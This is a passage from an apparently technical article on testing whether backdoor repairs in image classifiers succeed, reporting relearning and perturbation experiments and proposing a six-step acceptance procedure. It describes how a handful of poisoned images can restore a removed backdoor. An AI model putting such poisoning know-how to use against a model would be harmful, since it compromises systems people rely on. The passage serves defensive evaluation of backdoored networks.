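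| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| BTI | 1.08 → 100 | 0 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |

This is much stronger evidence than the perturbation searches because the clean network behaves so differently. With Blend, a single poisoned image brought I-BAU's ASR back to 100%, while the clean network's ASR reached only 8.12%. The results are averages over three random seeds.

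The test works only with a small number of poisoned images. Min and colleagues found that using 10 BadNets images instead of 5 would greatly increase even a clean network's ASR. Relearning also varies between networks. On ResNet-50, the Clean-Label backdoor's ASR returned to only 17.96% after FT-SAM and 23.73% after I-BAU, compared with 4.44% for the clean network.

Relearning the backdoor matters most when someone will train the repaired model again on data an attacker could influence. If nobody changes the weights, the attacker can't directly exploit the model's ability to relearn it.

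Min and colleagues therefore also looked for a perturbation that has the same effect as retraining. Their first version also fooled clean networks, so they added a penalty for fooling an exactly repaired network, which stood in for a clean one. The revised perturbations, limited to 16/255, raised the ASR of the repaired networks by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean networks. This contrast is useful, although the penalty was designed to produce it. Fitting the perturbations also requires triggered images and a retrained copy of the model.

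Results on the exact repair give another reason to doubt the search along the backdoor direction. Min and colleagues found that networks repaired this way resist relearning about as well as clean ones. Abad and colleagues used a similar repair, and their search often still succeeded on the resulting networks. If the exact repair removes the backdoor, the search is detecting something else, probably the ordinary weakness to adversarial examples.

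To explain why other repairs fail the relearning test, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the repaired and backdoored networks in different proportions. With most repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once more than half of the mix came from the backdoored network. With the exact repair, the ASR stayed low until that share exceeded 80%. Their defence, PAM, uses reconstructed triggers to move the weights further from the backdoored network. In the setting shown in the table, PAM's ASR after relearning was between 2.69% and 8.31%. A defender who expects further training on untrusted data could consider PAM instead of NAD.

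### An acceptance procedure

A defender without the trigger can find evidence that a repair failed, but can't prove that it succeeded. The procedure below is a proposal based on these experiments, and no one has tested it as a whole.

1. **Prepare a clean reference.** Take a network of the same architecture from a trusted source, fine-tune it on the clean set and apply the same repair to it. Use it as the baseline for every later test.
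2. **Measure clean accuracy.** Use held-out images and check each class separately, since a repair may damage the target class more than the others. Discard the model if any class falls below what the application needs.
3. **Rehearse the repair.** Plant several known backdoors in copies of the reference, including Blend and a lightly poisoned attack. Repair each copy with the settings used on the suspect model, with at least three random seeds, and measure ASR and R-Acc. Discard the repaired model if the rehearsal leaves an ASR clearly above the reference's, because those settings are known to miss some backdoors.
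4. **Reconstruct possible triggers.** Search the original suspect model for a pattern for every class, then apply these patterns to the repaired model and the reference. Discard the repaired model if a pattern still sends many more images to its class than it does in the reference.
5. **Search for shared perturbations.** For each class, fit one small perturbation on some clean images and test it on others, in both networks. Repeat the search, since the gap between clean and repaired networks can be under 10 points. Discard the model if one class is consistently much easier to reach than in the reference.
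6. **Test relearning if the model will be trained again.** Retrain the repaired rehearsal networks and the reference for five epochs on 1,000 images, with 1 to 10 of them poisoned. If the backdoors return in the rehearsal networks but the reference's ASR stays low, don't allow further training of the repaired model on untrusted data.

A defender who has the real trigger should test it on the repaired model at several strengths and positions, and run the relearning test on a copy. They should discard the model if its ASR is clearly above the reference's, or if its R-Acc is low and the reference classifies the same triggered images correctly. If the backdoor returns only after retraining, the model may still be usable as long as its weights stay fixed and occasional forced errors would not be dangerous. If a single forced error could cause serious harm, the defender should replace the suspect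 model with one trained on trusted data, even if the repaired version passes every test.
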